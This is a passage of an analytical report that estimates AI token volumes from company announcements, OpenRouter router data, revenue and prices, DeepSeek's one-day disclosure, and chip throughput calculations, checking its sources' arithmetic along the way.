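or about 7.8 quadrillion for the year. The official total is 2.7 times as large and implies an average of 58 trillion a day. Even growth in a straight line from 1 to 100 trillion would average only about 50 trillion. So either most of the increase came early in the year and growth then slowed sharply, or the annual total counts something that the daily figures leave out.

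The most quoted comparison, which CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026) also highlights, is that usage has grown more than 1,000-fold since early 2024. Most of that growth reflects a very low starting point. China was then using 100 billion tokens a day, less than a third of what Google's products processed that spring. The latest increase was 40% in about three months, which is close to fourfold a year if it continues. That is still fast, but far slower than the nearly hundredfold increase during 2025.

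People also keep citing old figures. TechNode (2026) reports that the deputy head of an official research institute cited the March figure of 140 trillion tokens a day in a television program previewed in July. If use had kept growing by 40% a quarter, the July figure would have been about 220 trillion, and anyone who took 140 trillion as current would have underestimated use by more than a third.

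### What a total can hide

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, show how little of a token total may be new text. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and works through 20 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 500 more from a tool, such as the results of a test. The model has to take in the whole history at every step:

- Input over the 20 steps: 5,000 + 6,000 + … + 24,000 = 290,000 tokens
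- Output: 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens
- Total processed: 300,000 tokens
- Input that the model had not already received or written in an earlier step: 5,000 + 19 × 500 = 14,500 tokens

About 95% of the input is repeated text, most of which the servers can handle as cached input with much less work. Output is 3% of the total. Counting all tokens instead of only the visible output makes the count 30 times larger here, compared with about 12 times larger in the lease example.

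The input-to-output ratio in this example is 29 to 1. Tunguz assumed 20 to 1 for Microsoft's customers in *We processed over 100t tokens this quarter, up 5x year over year*. At that ratio, Google's 1.23 billion tokens a second would include about 59 million output tokens. Google hasn't published its actual ratio, and Pichai didn't specify in his speech which tokens the total includes.

Hidden reasoning has the opposite effect because it raises output. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that reasoning models lengthened answers from hundreds of tokens to sometimes tens of thousands. If a tenth of a service's answers grow from 500 tokens to 20,000 and the rest stay the same, its output rises almost fivefold even if users ask no more questions than before.

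Developers also use different **tokenizers**, the software that cuts text into tokens. If one developer's tokenizer turns a document into 1,000 tokens and another's turns it into 1,300, the second will announce 30% more tokens for the same work. A developer that changes its tokenizer can cause a jump of that size in its own announced token counts.

Google's monthly total also includes text that nobody specifically asked a model to write. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. If each user saw one summary a day, and each summary took 10,000 tokens, mostly web pages the model read as input, the summaries would account for 750 trillion tokens a month, nearly a quarter of Google's total. These assumptions are invented, but the calculation illustrates how a change to the design of a search page could move the total by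 hundreds of trillions of tokens.

The API series is better evidence of use by other businesses, but Google's description of it has become looser. Until April 2026, Google described the traffic as "direct API use by our customers". In May and July, Pichai said only that "our model APIs" were processing it, which could also cover Google's own products if they use the same interface. Pichai compared July's rate with April's, which suggests the definition hadn't changed, but an analyst should check before joining the two parts of the series.

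### Totals over a year and tokens counted twice

Companies often present totals for a past period beside current rates. In May 2026, Pichai said that over 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months. Those customers therefore processed at least 375 trillion tokens over the year, or about 12 million a second. That minimum is less than 4% of Google's API rate that month. The true amount was certainly higher, because some customers used far more than a trillion. In April, 35 of the 330 customers then on the list had passed 10 trillion.

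Totals over a past period also understate current use when use is growing. If a customer's use grows by 40% a quarter and reaches 100 units in the latest quarter, the three earlier quarters were about 71, 51 and 36 units. The year's total is then about 258 units, whereas a year at the latest quarter's rate would total 400. Microsoft's figures for early 2025 show the same effect. Its 100 trillion tokens for the quarter average 1.1 trillion a day, but the last month averaged 1.6 trillion a day.

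Adding up the token volumes that different companies announce can count the same tokens more than once. A software company might send a 5,000-token request through OpenRouter, an API router, to an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts. OpenRouter and Microsoft would both count the request, and the software company and OpenAI might count it too. If all four did, the sum of their figures would include 20,000 tokens for that one request.

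The risk of counting tokens twice is largest for big corporate users. Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which estimates that Meta is an important customer of Anthropic. Anthropic could also count the tokens Meta got from its models, and a cloud company could count any processed on its service. But a sum of announcements leaves out companies that announce nothing, including Anthropic. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody has the data to work out which is larger.

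### An estimate for the whole world

The research newsletter Exponential View estimates that AI models process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5.1 billion a second. It's unclear whether Exponential View added up companies' announced volumes or worked backward from their revenue. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* discusses the newsletter's account of customer spending on generative AI, which came to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A token total calculated from that spending would depend heavily on the assumed prices, while one based on announcements would have the same gaps and double counting as the announcements.

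The public figures provide a rough check:

| | Tokens per second | Share of 5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| China, March 2026 | 1.62 billion | 31% |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 1.23 billion | 24% |
| OpenAI, API, March 2026 | 0.25 billion | 5% |
| Everything else | 2.0 billion | 40% |

"Everything else" has to cover ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta's own models, the models that Microsoft and Amazon host, and open-weight models outside China. Two billion tokens a second is believable, but so is one billion or four billion. The check would also be partly circular if Exponential View used the Chinese and Google totals as inputs.

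Revenue is another check on the estimate. If the $30 billion and the 40 quadrillion tokens cover the same quarter, revenue averaged 75 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's prices in July 2026, after a round of cuts, ranged from $0.20 for a million input tokens on a cheap model to $12 for a million output tokens on a stronger one. An average toward the bottom of that range makes sense when most tokens are input and customers don't pay directly for many of them, such as those in search summaries. So the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

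Epoch AI put worldwide demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It based that range partly on Google's totals and partly on token use at the largest technology companies, extrapolated to all the world's software engineers. Exponential View's figure of 5.1 billion is above that range. But Epoch AI compares its range with the number of output tokens that the world's chips could produce. If only one token in 21 is output, Exponential View's figure falls to about 240 million, near the bottom of the range. The two estimates could therefore be close or differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on which tokens each counts.

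### What a rise in tokens shows

Google's token total rose 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, but the compute used to process those tokens probably rose by less. Google said in April that it had cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3. If the cost per token had fallen by 30% across all its products, processing 6.7 times as many tokens would have cost 4.7 times as much.

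A change in the mix of models can also change the compute used per token. Rijo reports that from October 9, 2026, free users of the Gemini app could use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they had before. A question to Flash-Lite may take as many tokens as one to a larger model, but it needs less compute. Google's token total could therefore keep rising while the compute behind its free service fell.

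Announced volumes also don't measure demand when chips are short. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", so its API rate partly reflects how many chips Google could make available. A jump in the next quarter might mean a new data center opened.

Token volume is only weakly linked to **revenue** because prices vary so much. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes the company's July price cuts, which included an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. Customers would have to use five times as many Luna tokens for OpenAI's revenue from that model to stay the same. After the cut, Luna cost 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra costs ten times as much for each. Meta's 70 trillion tokens would cost $17 million a month on Luna and $173 million on Terra, assuming 20 input tokens for every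 output token and no discount for cached input.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta accounts for only 3–5% of Anthropic's business despite its heavy token use. Google receives no per-token payment for much of its volume, because advertising funds Search.

People disagree about whether more tokens mean more useful work. CnTechPost reports that Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, regards token use as a key indicator of how much value the AI industry can create. Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption. Friar disagrees: "Customers do not buy tokens for their own sake." Friar thinks the right measure is the cost of a successful result, including retries and the time people spend checking the work.

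Friar was promoting OpenAI's efficiency, but one of the examples shows how token volume can mislead as a measure of progress. OpenAI changed how its software retained reasoning and managed context for GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the model. Its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

Requests are somewhat better evidence of usefulness than tokens, because longer answers don't inflate the number of requests. Google said that daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million, so requests per user roughly tripled. People were finding more reasons to use the app, although a count of requests doesn't measure how many of the answers helped them.

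## Using router statistics and prices

Companies' announcements rarely show which models processed the tokens or what customers paid for them. An API router records both, because every request it forwards names a model and is billed. Researchers can also use prices to estimate the token volume of a company that doesn't disclose it, by dividing the company's revenue by the average price of a token.

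### What OpenRouter records and publishes

OpenRouter is the largest public router. It offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to Stripe, the payments company that agreed to buy it in August 2026. A developer buys credits and sends every request to OpenRouter in one format. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider that runs the chosen model, and tries another provider if the first returns an error. The provider reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the developer's credits.

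According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenRouter adds no markup to providers' prices and earns money from a fee on credit purchases. Customers can also connect their own provider accounts, an arrangement called "bring your own key". The provider then bills them directly, and OpenRouter only routes the traffic.

By default, OpenRouter stores the time, model and token counts of each request, but not the text. Its *Data API* provides daily token totals since January 2025 for the 50 most-used models, plus one combined figure for the rest. Each total adds input and output together, so it doesn't show how much text a model generated. The counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, which makes comparisons between developers approximate. The public data also leaves out private models and customers who don't allow anyone to retain their data. Free versions of models have separate entries,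 so an analyst can remove them when they rank in the top 50.

### The 100-trillion-token study

In December 2025 a16z and OpenRouter published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, most of them from the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers used metadata on billions of requests and never saw the text. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts to find out what people used the models for. The sampled customers had agreed to this in return for a discount, so the sample probably underrepresents companies with confidential data.

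| | Early in the data | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average input per request | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output per request | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |
| Programming's share of tokens | About 11% | Over 50% |
| Share of tokens processed by reasoning models | Close to zero | Over 50% |

Someone who sent the same number of requests throughout would have used almost four times as many tokens by the end. The last row covers all tokens that reasoning models processed, including input, so it doesn't mean that half of all tokens were hidden reasoning.

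The study gives an average of over 6,000 tokens for input alone but 5,400 for input and output combined, so the two averages can't both describe the same requests. Epoch AI takes an average output of about 800 tokens from the same study, twice the figure in the table. The ratio of input to output was about 15 to 1 if the table's output figure is right, or about 7.5 to 1 if Epoch AI's is.

Open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and more than half of their use was roleplay and storytelling. But Anthropic's models received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, while OpenAI's received about 8% near the end. These figures aren't market shares, because OpenRouter handled only about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI's own API in late 2025.

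### Volumes in 2026

OpenRouter has grown enormously since the study.

| Date | As reported | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 100 trillion a year | 0.3 trillion |
| Late 2025 | Over 1 trillion a day | 1 trillion |
| May 2026 | About 1.5 quadrillion a year | 4.1 trillion |
| August 2026 | Over 10 trillion a day | 10 trillion |
| Early September 2026 | 137 trillion a week | 19.6 trillion |

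The two May figures are run rates from *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. a16z gave the late 2025 figure, and OpenRouter gave the August figure when it announced the sale to Stripe. The September figure comes from EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026), which puts it at 20 times the level at the start of the year. That implies a starting level of just under 1 trillion tokens a day, in line with a16z's figure.

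The apparent doubling between August and early September is harder to interpret. "Over 10 trillion" may have been a loose description of a larger number, or a free offer may have inflated a single week's figure. Free offers do distort this data. For example, a16z left xAI out of one of its charts because xAI had temporarily given away a popular model.

OpenRouter reports that its token volume rose another 37% in October. If it averaged 137 trillion tokens a week in September, its October rate was nearly 10 quadrillion a year.

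### How representative is it?

In May, OpenRouter processed about 48 million tokens a second, or 0.9% of the spring estimate of 5.1 billion worldwide. Its autumn figure of ten quadrillion tokens a year is about 320 million a second. Comparing that with the spring estimate exaggerates OpenRouter's share, at 6%, because it ignores growth in worldwide volume since then. If worldwide volume grew at a tenfold annual rate, it reached about 16 billion tokens a second by November, and OpenRouter's share was 2%. If it only doubled, as Google's API traffic did between April and October, the share was 3%.

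Estimating OpenRouter's share from spending gives a similar result. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $140 million in July. If that is about 5% of what customers spend through OpenRouter, they were spending $2.8 billion a year. Customers worldwide spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter, a rate of $120 billion a year, which would put OpenRouter's share at 2.3%. Spending has grown since then, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. If total spending had also doubled by July, OpenRouter's share would be 1.2%.

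A random sample of 1% or 2% could still be very informative, but OpenRouter's customers differ from other users in several ways. People who use ChatGPT or Claude for free or by subscription don't appear in the data. Large companies also have a reason not to buy through OpenRouter, because it doesn't normally offer volume discounts. A company that spends enough to negotiate a lower price would usually buy directly from the developer or bring its own key.

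China is also mostly missing from OpenRouter's data. Simplified Chinese made up about 5% of tokens in the 2025 study, but China accounted for nearly a third of the worldwide estimate in spring 2026.

Users of cheap and free models, on the other hand, are overrepresented. Asplund reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by July, but Tunguz notes that open models still account for only a fraction of inference overall. Open models are well suited to routers because many companies run the same model and customers want to switch to whichever company is cheapest. Free versions add to the volume. Customers who have bought at least 10 credits can send free models 1,000 requests a day, so someone sending coding requests of 20,000 tokens could use 20 million tokens a day for free.

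Router data is incomplete even for open models, because people can run small ones on their own computers. The study found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that these are the models people are most likely to run themselves, and that routers don't record such use. a16z makes the same point in the study and accepts that total use of small models may have grown.

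A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. In the study, customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 15 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the two models had processed equal numbers of tokens, Claude would have accounted for 93% of the spending on them.

OpenRouter's data is therefore most useful for studying its own customers, such as how quickly they adopt a new model or how long their requests are. It can also show the size of small companies that publish little. For example, EconoTimes reports that the provider Venice handled about 87 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in October. Applying OpenRouter's model shares to worldwide usage would greatly overstate the share of open models.

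### A second gateway

Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, also runs a gateway to AI models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* that the gateway's token volume rose 59% in July 2026 while customers' spending rose 37%. The average price per token fell 13.6%, which is consistent with those figures (1.37 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 0.86).

OpenRouter's revenue per token fell much further, by about 60% since March according to Asplund, which is equivalent to a steady 20% a month over four months. Tokens grew faster than spending on both gateways, so the pattern doesn't seem peculiar to OpenRouter. The size of the difference seems to depend on who the customers are.

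Asplund's own figures don't fit together as well. Growth of 29% a month for four months multiplies revenue by about 2.8. If revenue per token fell 60% over the same period, volume must have grown roughly sevenfold, but Asplund says it nearly tripled. Perhaps the figures cover different periods.

The average price can fall without any price cuts if customers shift toward cheaper models. Suppose customers divide their tokens equally between a model that costs $5 per million and one that costs 50 cents, for an average of $2.75. If the expensive model's share falls to 42%, the average falls by about as much as Vercel's did.

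Rolfes interprets Vercel's data as showing that lower prices lead people to use more. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if customers had started new projects that happened to suit cheaper models. The a16z study found that, across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, which offers little support for a strong price effect. However, the study compares different models, so this result doesn't show what happens when one model becomes cheaper.

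### Turning revenue into tokens

The first step in converting revenue into tokens is to work out the blended price:

**Blended price = (uncached share × uncached price) + (cached share × cached price) + (output share × output price)**

The three shares are fractions of all tokens processed and add up to 1. Dividing revenue by the blended price gives the number of tokens.

Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose all of it came from sales at the Claude Opus 5 prices given in Lauricella's interview, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Suppose also that cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, or 50 cents per million tokens, and that customers send 25 input tokens for every output token. The remaining unknown is the cache rate, the share of input that is cached.

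| For every 26 million tokens | 50% of input cached | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 12.5 million × $5 = $62.50 | 2.5 million × $5 = $12.50 |
| Cached input | 12.5 million × $0.50 = $6.25 | 22.5 million × $0.50 = $11.25 |
| Output | 1 million × $25 = $25.00 | 1 million × $25 = $25.00 |
| Total | $93.75 | $48.75 |
| **Blended price per million tokens** | **$3.61** | **$1.88** |
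| **Tokens for $11.5 billion** | **3.2 quadrillion** | **6.1 quadrillion** |

Raising the assumed cache rate from 50% to 90% almost doubles the estimate, and Anthropic doesn't publish the actual rate. An agent that rereads its whole history at every step could have a rate above 90%, while a service that mostly answers short, unrelated questions could have one well below 50%.

The assumed ratio of input to output also affects the estimates, moving total tokens and output tokens in opposite directions. With 15 input tokens per output token instead of 25, and 90% of input cached, the blended price rises to $2.45. Estimated total tokens fall from 6.1 to 4.7 quadrillion, but estimated output rises from 236 to 293 trillion. An analyst estimating how much text a model wrote should therefore calculate output directly instead of taking a fixed percentage of an uncertain total.

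This calculation is an illustration, because Anthropic doesn't sell everything at Opus 5 prices. Fable 5 costs twice as much for both input and output, so each dollar of revenue from it would represent half as many tokens. A dollar would represent more tokens if it came from Anthropic's smaller models or from customers with negotiated discounts.

Subscriptions are a more serious problem, since a subscriber pays the same monthly price however much they use. If a customer on a $200 plan uses tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API, the method counts only a fifth of them. It counts none of the tokens that free users consume.

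Quoting only the output price is common but misleading. Rolfes calculates that Opus 5 customers pay roughly 0.0033 cents per generated word, which is only the output price of $25 per million tokens at 0.75 words per token. In the 90% column above, input costs almost as much as output, so the full cost per generated word is nearly twice Rolfes's figure.

Using prices from a router avoids some of these assumptions, because they reflect what customers paid after caching. At the $1.94 per million tokens that OpenRouter's customers paid for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, $11.5 billion would buy 5.9 quadrillion tokens, near the top of the range in the table. But Claude Sonnet 4 is an older model, and the study's prices exclude customers who brought their own keys. The study's median price of 73 cents per million tokens is even less suitable, because it appears to be the median across categories of use,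 such as programming and health, regardless of how many tokens each category used.

The same method can convert an individual's spending limit into a number of tokens. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that this buys about 5 million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The estimate assumes 25 input tokens per output token and an 80% cache rate.

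The Opus 5 prices used above reproduce the Opus 4.7 result. For each million output tokens, the engineer pays $25 for the output, $25 for 5 million uncached input tokens and $10 for 20 million cached ones. The total is $60, so $300 buys 5 million output tokens. Without caching, the total would be $150, and $300 would buy only 2 million. Kimi's output costs $4 per million tokens, and Epoch AI's figure of 25 million output tokens implies about $8 more for the accompanying input.

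If we know only that an engineer spent $300, our estimates of their token use therefore differ by a factor of five, depending on the model. The two estimates are 130 million and 650 million total tokens a day, including input.

### DeepSeek's one-day disclosure

The Chinese developer DeepSeek once published its token counts, chip use and prices for the same day, so these methods can be tested on real data. The figures cover its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time, and include traffic from its website, app and API.

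DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial English copy of the text, reports 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and 168 billion output tokens. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* adds that the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips, so the average was 1,814 chips.

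DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

**1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072**

It then calculated what the day's tokens would have earned at R1's prices, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Uncached input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
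| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| **Total** | **776 billion** | **$0.72 (blended)** | **$562,100** |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and rounding in the token counts explains the small difference. The theoretical profit is 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue.

DeepSeek never earned this revenue, because V3 was much cheaper than R1, people used the website and app for free, and the company gave discounts at night. It hasn't disclosed how much each of these reduced revenue. If half of the tokens had been free and the rest had sold for half of R1's prices on average, the day's revenue would have been about $140,000 and the margin 38%. The $87,072 cost is hypothetical too. It is a rental bill for serving users, and leaves out research, training and staff.

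Copies of the disclosure differ on an important unit. DeepSeek AI Insights gives the average speed of "each H800" as about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the same speeds for each H800 node, which is a server with eight chips.

The speeds given are per server, not per chip. The service processed about 7.04 million input tokens and 1.94 million output tokens a second. At those speeds, that takes 95.5 servers for prefill and 131.4 for decode, or about 227 in total, which matches the average number of servers. Applying them to single chips would overestimate a chip's throughput eightfold, because each server has eight chips.

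The chip count also gives a rough idea of how little of DeepSeek's hardware was serving users. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm that shares its chips, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s. The 1,814 chips would be 3.6% of the total or 18% of the H800s. Neither percentage measures the share of DeepSeek's chips used for inference, because SemiAnalysis's count is an outside estimate and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading.

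DeepSeek's numbers also show how far off the blended price method can be when an analyst assumes the wrong mix of tokens. Suppose an analyst knew R1's prices and the theoretical revenue of $562,027, but not the token counts. Epoch AI's assumptions for coding agents (25 input tokens per output token, with 80% of input cached) would give a blended price of about 30 cents per million tokens and an estimate of 1.9 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the true total of 776 billion. The estimate for output alone would be 73 billion tokens, less than half the true 168 billion.

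Most of the error comes from the input-to-output ratio, which was only 3.6 to 1 at DeepSeek. An analyst who had that ratio right but ignored caching would have estimated 621 billion tokens, just 20% too low. This is a favorable test because it uses revenue that covers every token at a known price. With DeepSeek's actual revenue, the analyst would also have had to guess how many tokens the company gave away.

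## Estimating how many tokens the world's chips can produce

DeepSeek's disclosure shows how fast one company's servers ran on one day in early 2025. Nobody has measured this for all the world's chips, so an estimate has to start from how a chip handles a request. Epoch AI made the most detailed public estimate in May 2026, calculating how many output tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Reversing the calculation gives the number of chips needed to produce a given volume of tokens.

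### What slows a chip down

As the chips read the input during prefill, they save some intermediate results for every token, called the **KV cache** (for "keys and values"). In decode, the chips use the KV cache to generate each new token, so they don't have to process the earlier text again. Cached input works the same way, except that the servers keep the KV cache from one request to the next.

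Chips spend time on two things: doing calculations, and moving data between memory and the circuits that calculate. The two can mostly happen at once, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower one:

**Time = the longer of computing time and data-moving time**

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. Attention, the step that relates each token to all the earlier ones, adds more operations. Doubling the length of the input therefore roughly quadruples the total work on attention.

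Most of the data to be moved is the model's parameters. At half a byte each, Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips have to read them from memory on every pass through the network. A prefill pass covers thousands of tokens, but a decode pass produces only one token per request, so a rack serving a single user would spend nearly all its time reading parameters.

The solution is **batching**, which means serving many requests together so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them, though every user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer system. With five requests at a time, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second but only 32 for each user, and one user in ten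 waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A figure for a chip's speed therefore means little without the batch size.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's main example is a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Together they can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. The rack serves a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

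1. **Prefill, computing.** Each request needs 8,000 × 64 billion = 512 trillion operations, which take 0.71 milliseconds (ms). Attention brings this to about 1 ms, or 1.0B ms for the batch.
2. **Prefill, moving data.** Reading the parameters once takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.9 ms for the whole batch. Writing each request's KV cache of 280 megabytes adds only 0.0005 ms.
3. **Decode, computing.** Writing 1,000 tokens takes about 0.3 ms per request, or 0.3B ms.
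4. **Decode, moving data.** The rack reads the parameters 1,000 times, which takes 868 ms for the batch. It also reads each request's KV cache 1,000 times, which adds 0.5 ms per request. The total is 868 + 0.5B ms.

In step 3 of the published version, Epoch AI describes 0.3 ms as the time for each decoding step, but it is the time for all 1,000 steps. The next calculation uses 0.5 ms without explaining the change. The 0.3 ms figure looks closer to correct. Decode handles an eighth as many tokens as prefill, but each one attends to about twice as much text, and Kimi's design makes attention take three to four times as much computation per token in decode. Attention should therefore take about as long as in prefill, 0.2 to 0.3 ms, and the parameters add 0.09 ms.

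Epoch AI makes a smaller error in its formula for the average context length during decode. The formula takes half the sum of input and output, which would give 4,500 tokens. The correct average is the input plus half the output, or 8,500 tokens, which is the number Epoch AI actually uses.

Prefill is limited by computing and decode mostly by moving data. Operators exploit this with **chunked prefill**, in which the chips start computing the next batch's prefill while decode is waiting for memory. The time for a full cycle is then the longer of the two totals:

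**Cycle time = the longer of 1.3B ms and (869 + 0.5B) ms**

The rack produces 1,000 × B tokens per cycle. Using 0.5 ms for decode changes the first term to 1.5B.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, with 0.3 ms | Tokens per second, with 0.5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 730,000 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 769,000 | 667,000 |

Output at first rises almost in proportion to the batch size, because each read of the parameters serves every request in the batch. It stops rising once computing becomes the limit, at 869 requests with Epoch AI's later figure or about 1,090 with the earlier one. The difference between the two figures changes the maximum output by 15%, which is small compared with the differences discussed below.

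Epoch AI also includes **speculative decoding**, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This can triple decode speed for a given batch, but it doesn't help once computing is the limit. After including speculative decoding and treating attention in more detail, Epoch AI gives the rack's theoretical output as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another.

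### Checking against real runs

Real servers are slower than this, partly because the chips also have to send data to each other. Epoch AI therefore compared its predictions with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, an open benchmark that covers fixed-length requests and long sessions with coding agents, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

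For each run, Epoch AI predicted the wait for the first token and the time for each later token. It then adjusted three numbers to minimize the typical error. The best fit had chips computing at 65% of their stated speed and moving data at 30%, with an extra delay of 5 ms per step. The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, probably because it also reflects the time chips spend communicating.

Calibration lowers the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens a second, close to 65% of the theoretical figure, as expected for a rack limited by compute.

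This correction may be too small. The uncalibrated predictions were on average five times the measured results. Epoch AI lowered its main estimate by only about a third because it found that the gap shrinks at higher throughput. But the fastest runs in the data used much smaller systems than a full 72-chip rack, so the main estimate extrapolates beyond the benchmark data. If full racks also produced only a fifth of the predicted throughput, each would produce about 130,000 tokens a second.

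### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips for about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300. The GB300 rack computes 50% faster but reads memory no faster. Even if it produced no more than a GB200 rack, 48,000 racks at 400,000 tokens a second would give 19.2 billion, close to Epoch AI's result of 20 billion. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two longer inputs typical of agents:

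| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second, including input |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, mostly because each output token comes with 16 times as much input. The last column falls by less than a factor of three, mostly because attention takes more chip time.

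These totals hold only if every one of these chips serves only Kimi K2.6, around the clock and in full batches. Some of the chips sold by December 2025 weren't yet running. But GB200s and GB300s made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute, so older Nvidia chips and those from Google and Amazon would add to the total.

For agents, the least realistic assumption is that no input is cached, since most of an agent's input can be. Suppose the servers have already cached 95% of a 128,000-token input. The last 5% accounts for 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of the attention work and 5% of the rest, so prefill needs at least 90% less computing. Output wouldn't rise tenfold, because decode still has to read the whole KV cache for every token, but the estimate of 0.5 billion is probably well below what the chips could deliver to real agents.

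Memory limits how much caching can help. SemiAnalysis points out that long conversations fill up the chips' memory, so operators have to move KV caches to slower storage and back. Nexithon describes an eight-hour test of this by WEKA and Nebius, with 512 active coding sessions on an eight-chip server. When the server kept KV caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work went to text it had already processed. Adding shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in the result, but the test does show that the output of identical chips can differ by almost a factor of four depending on how KV caches are stored, which chip counts don't capture.

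### Comparing like with like

Epoch AI compared its capacity figures with estimated worldwide demand of about 5 billion tokens a second. It concluded that these chips could serve all of that demand with short or medium inputs, but implied that they couldn't with long ones. The comparison mixes units, because the 5 billion includes input tokens and the capacity figures count only output tokens. Epoch AI avoided this mistake for Google by dividing the company's 1.2 billion tokens a second by nine to get about 130 million output tokens a second.

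Doing the same for the world means dividing 5 billion by 9, 26 or 129, depending on the length of the input:

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | World demand, output tokens per second | Capacity, output tokens per second | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.56 billion | 20 billion | 2.8% |
| 25,000 | 0.19 billion | 6 billion | 3.2% |
| 128,000 | 0.04 billion | 0.5 billion | 7.8% |

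In the last row, demand falls from ten times capacity to less than a twelfth of it. The chips could have served the estimated volume many times over, even at the longest inputs.

Benchmarks can cause the same confusion. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, for example, defines a server's total throughput as input plus output tokens, including input tokens served from the cache. A server could score far higher on that measure than on Epoch AI's without producing any more text.

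### How fast capacity is growing

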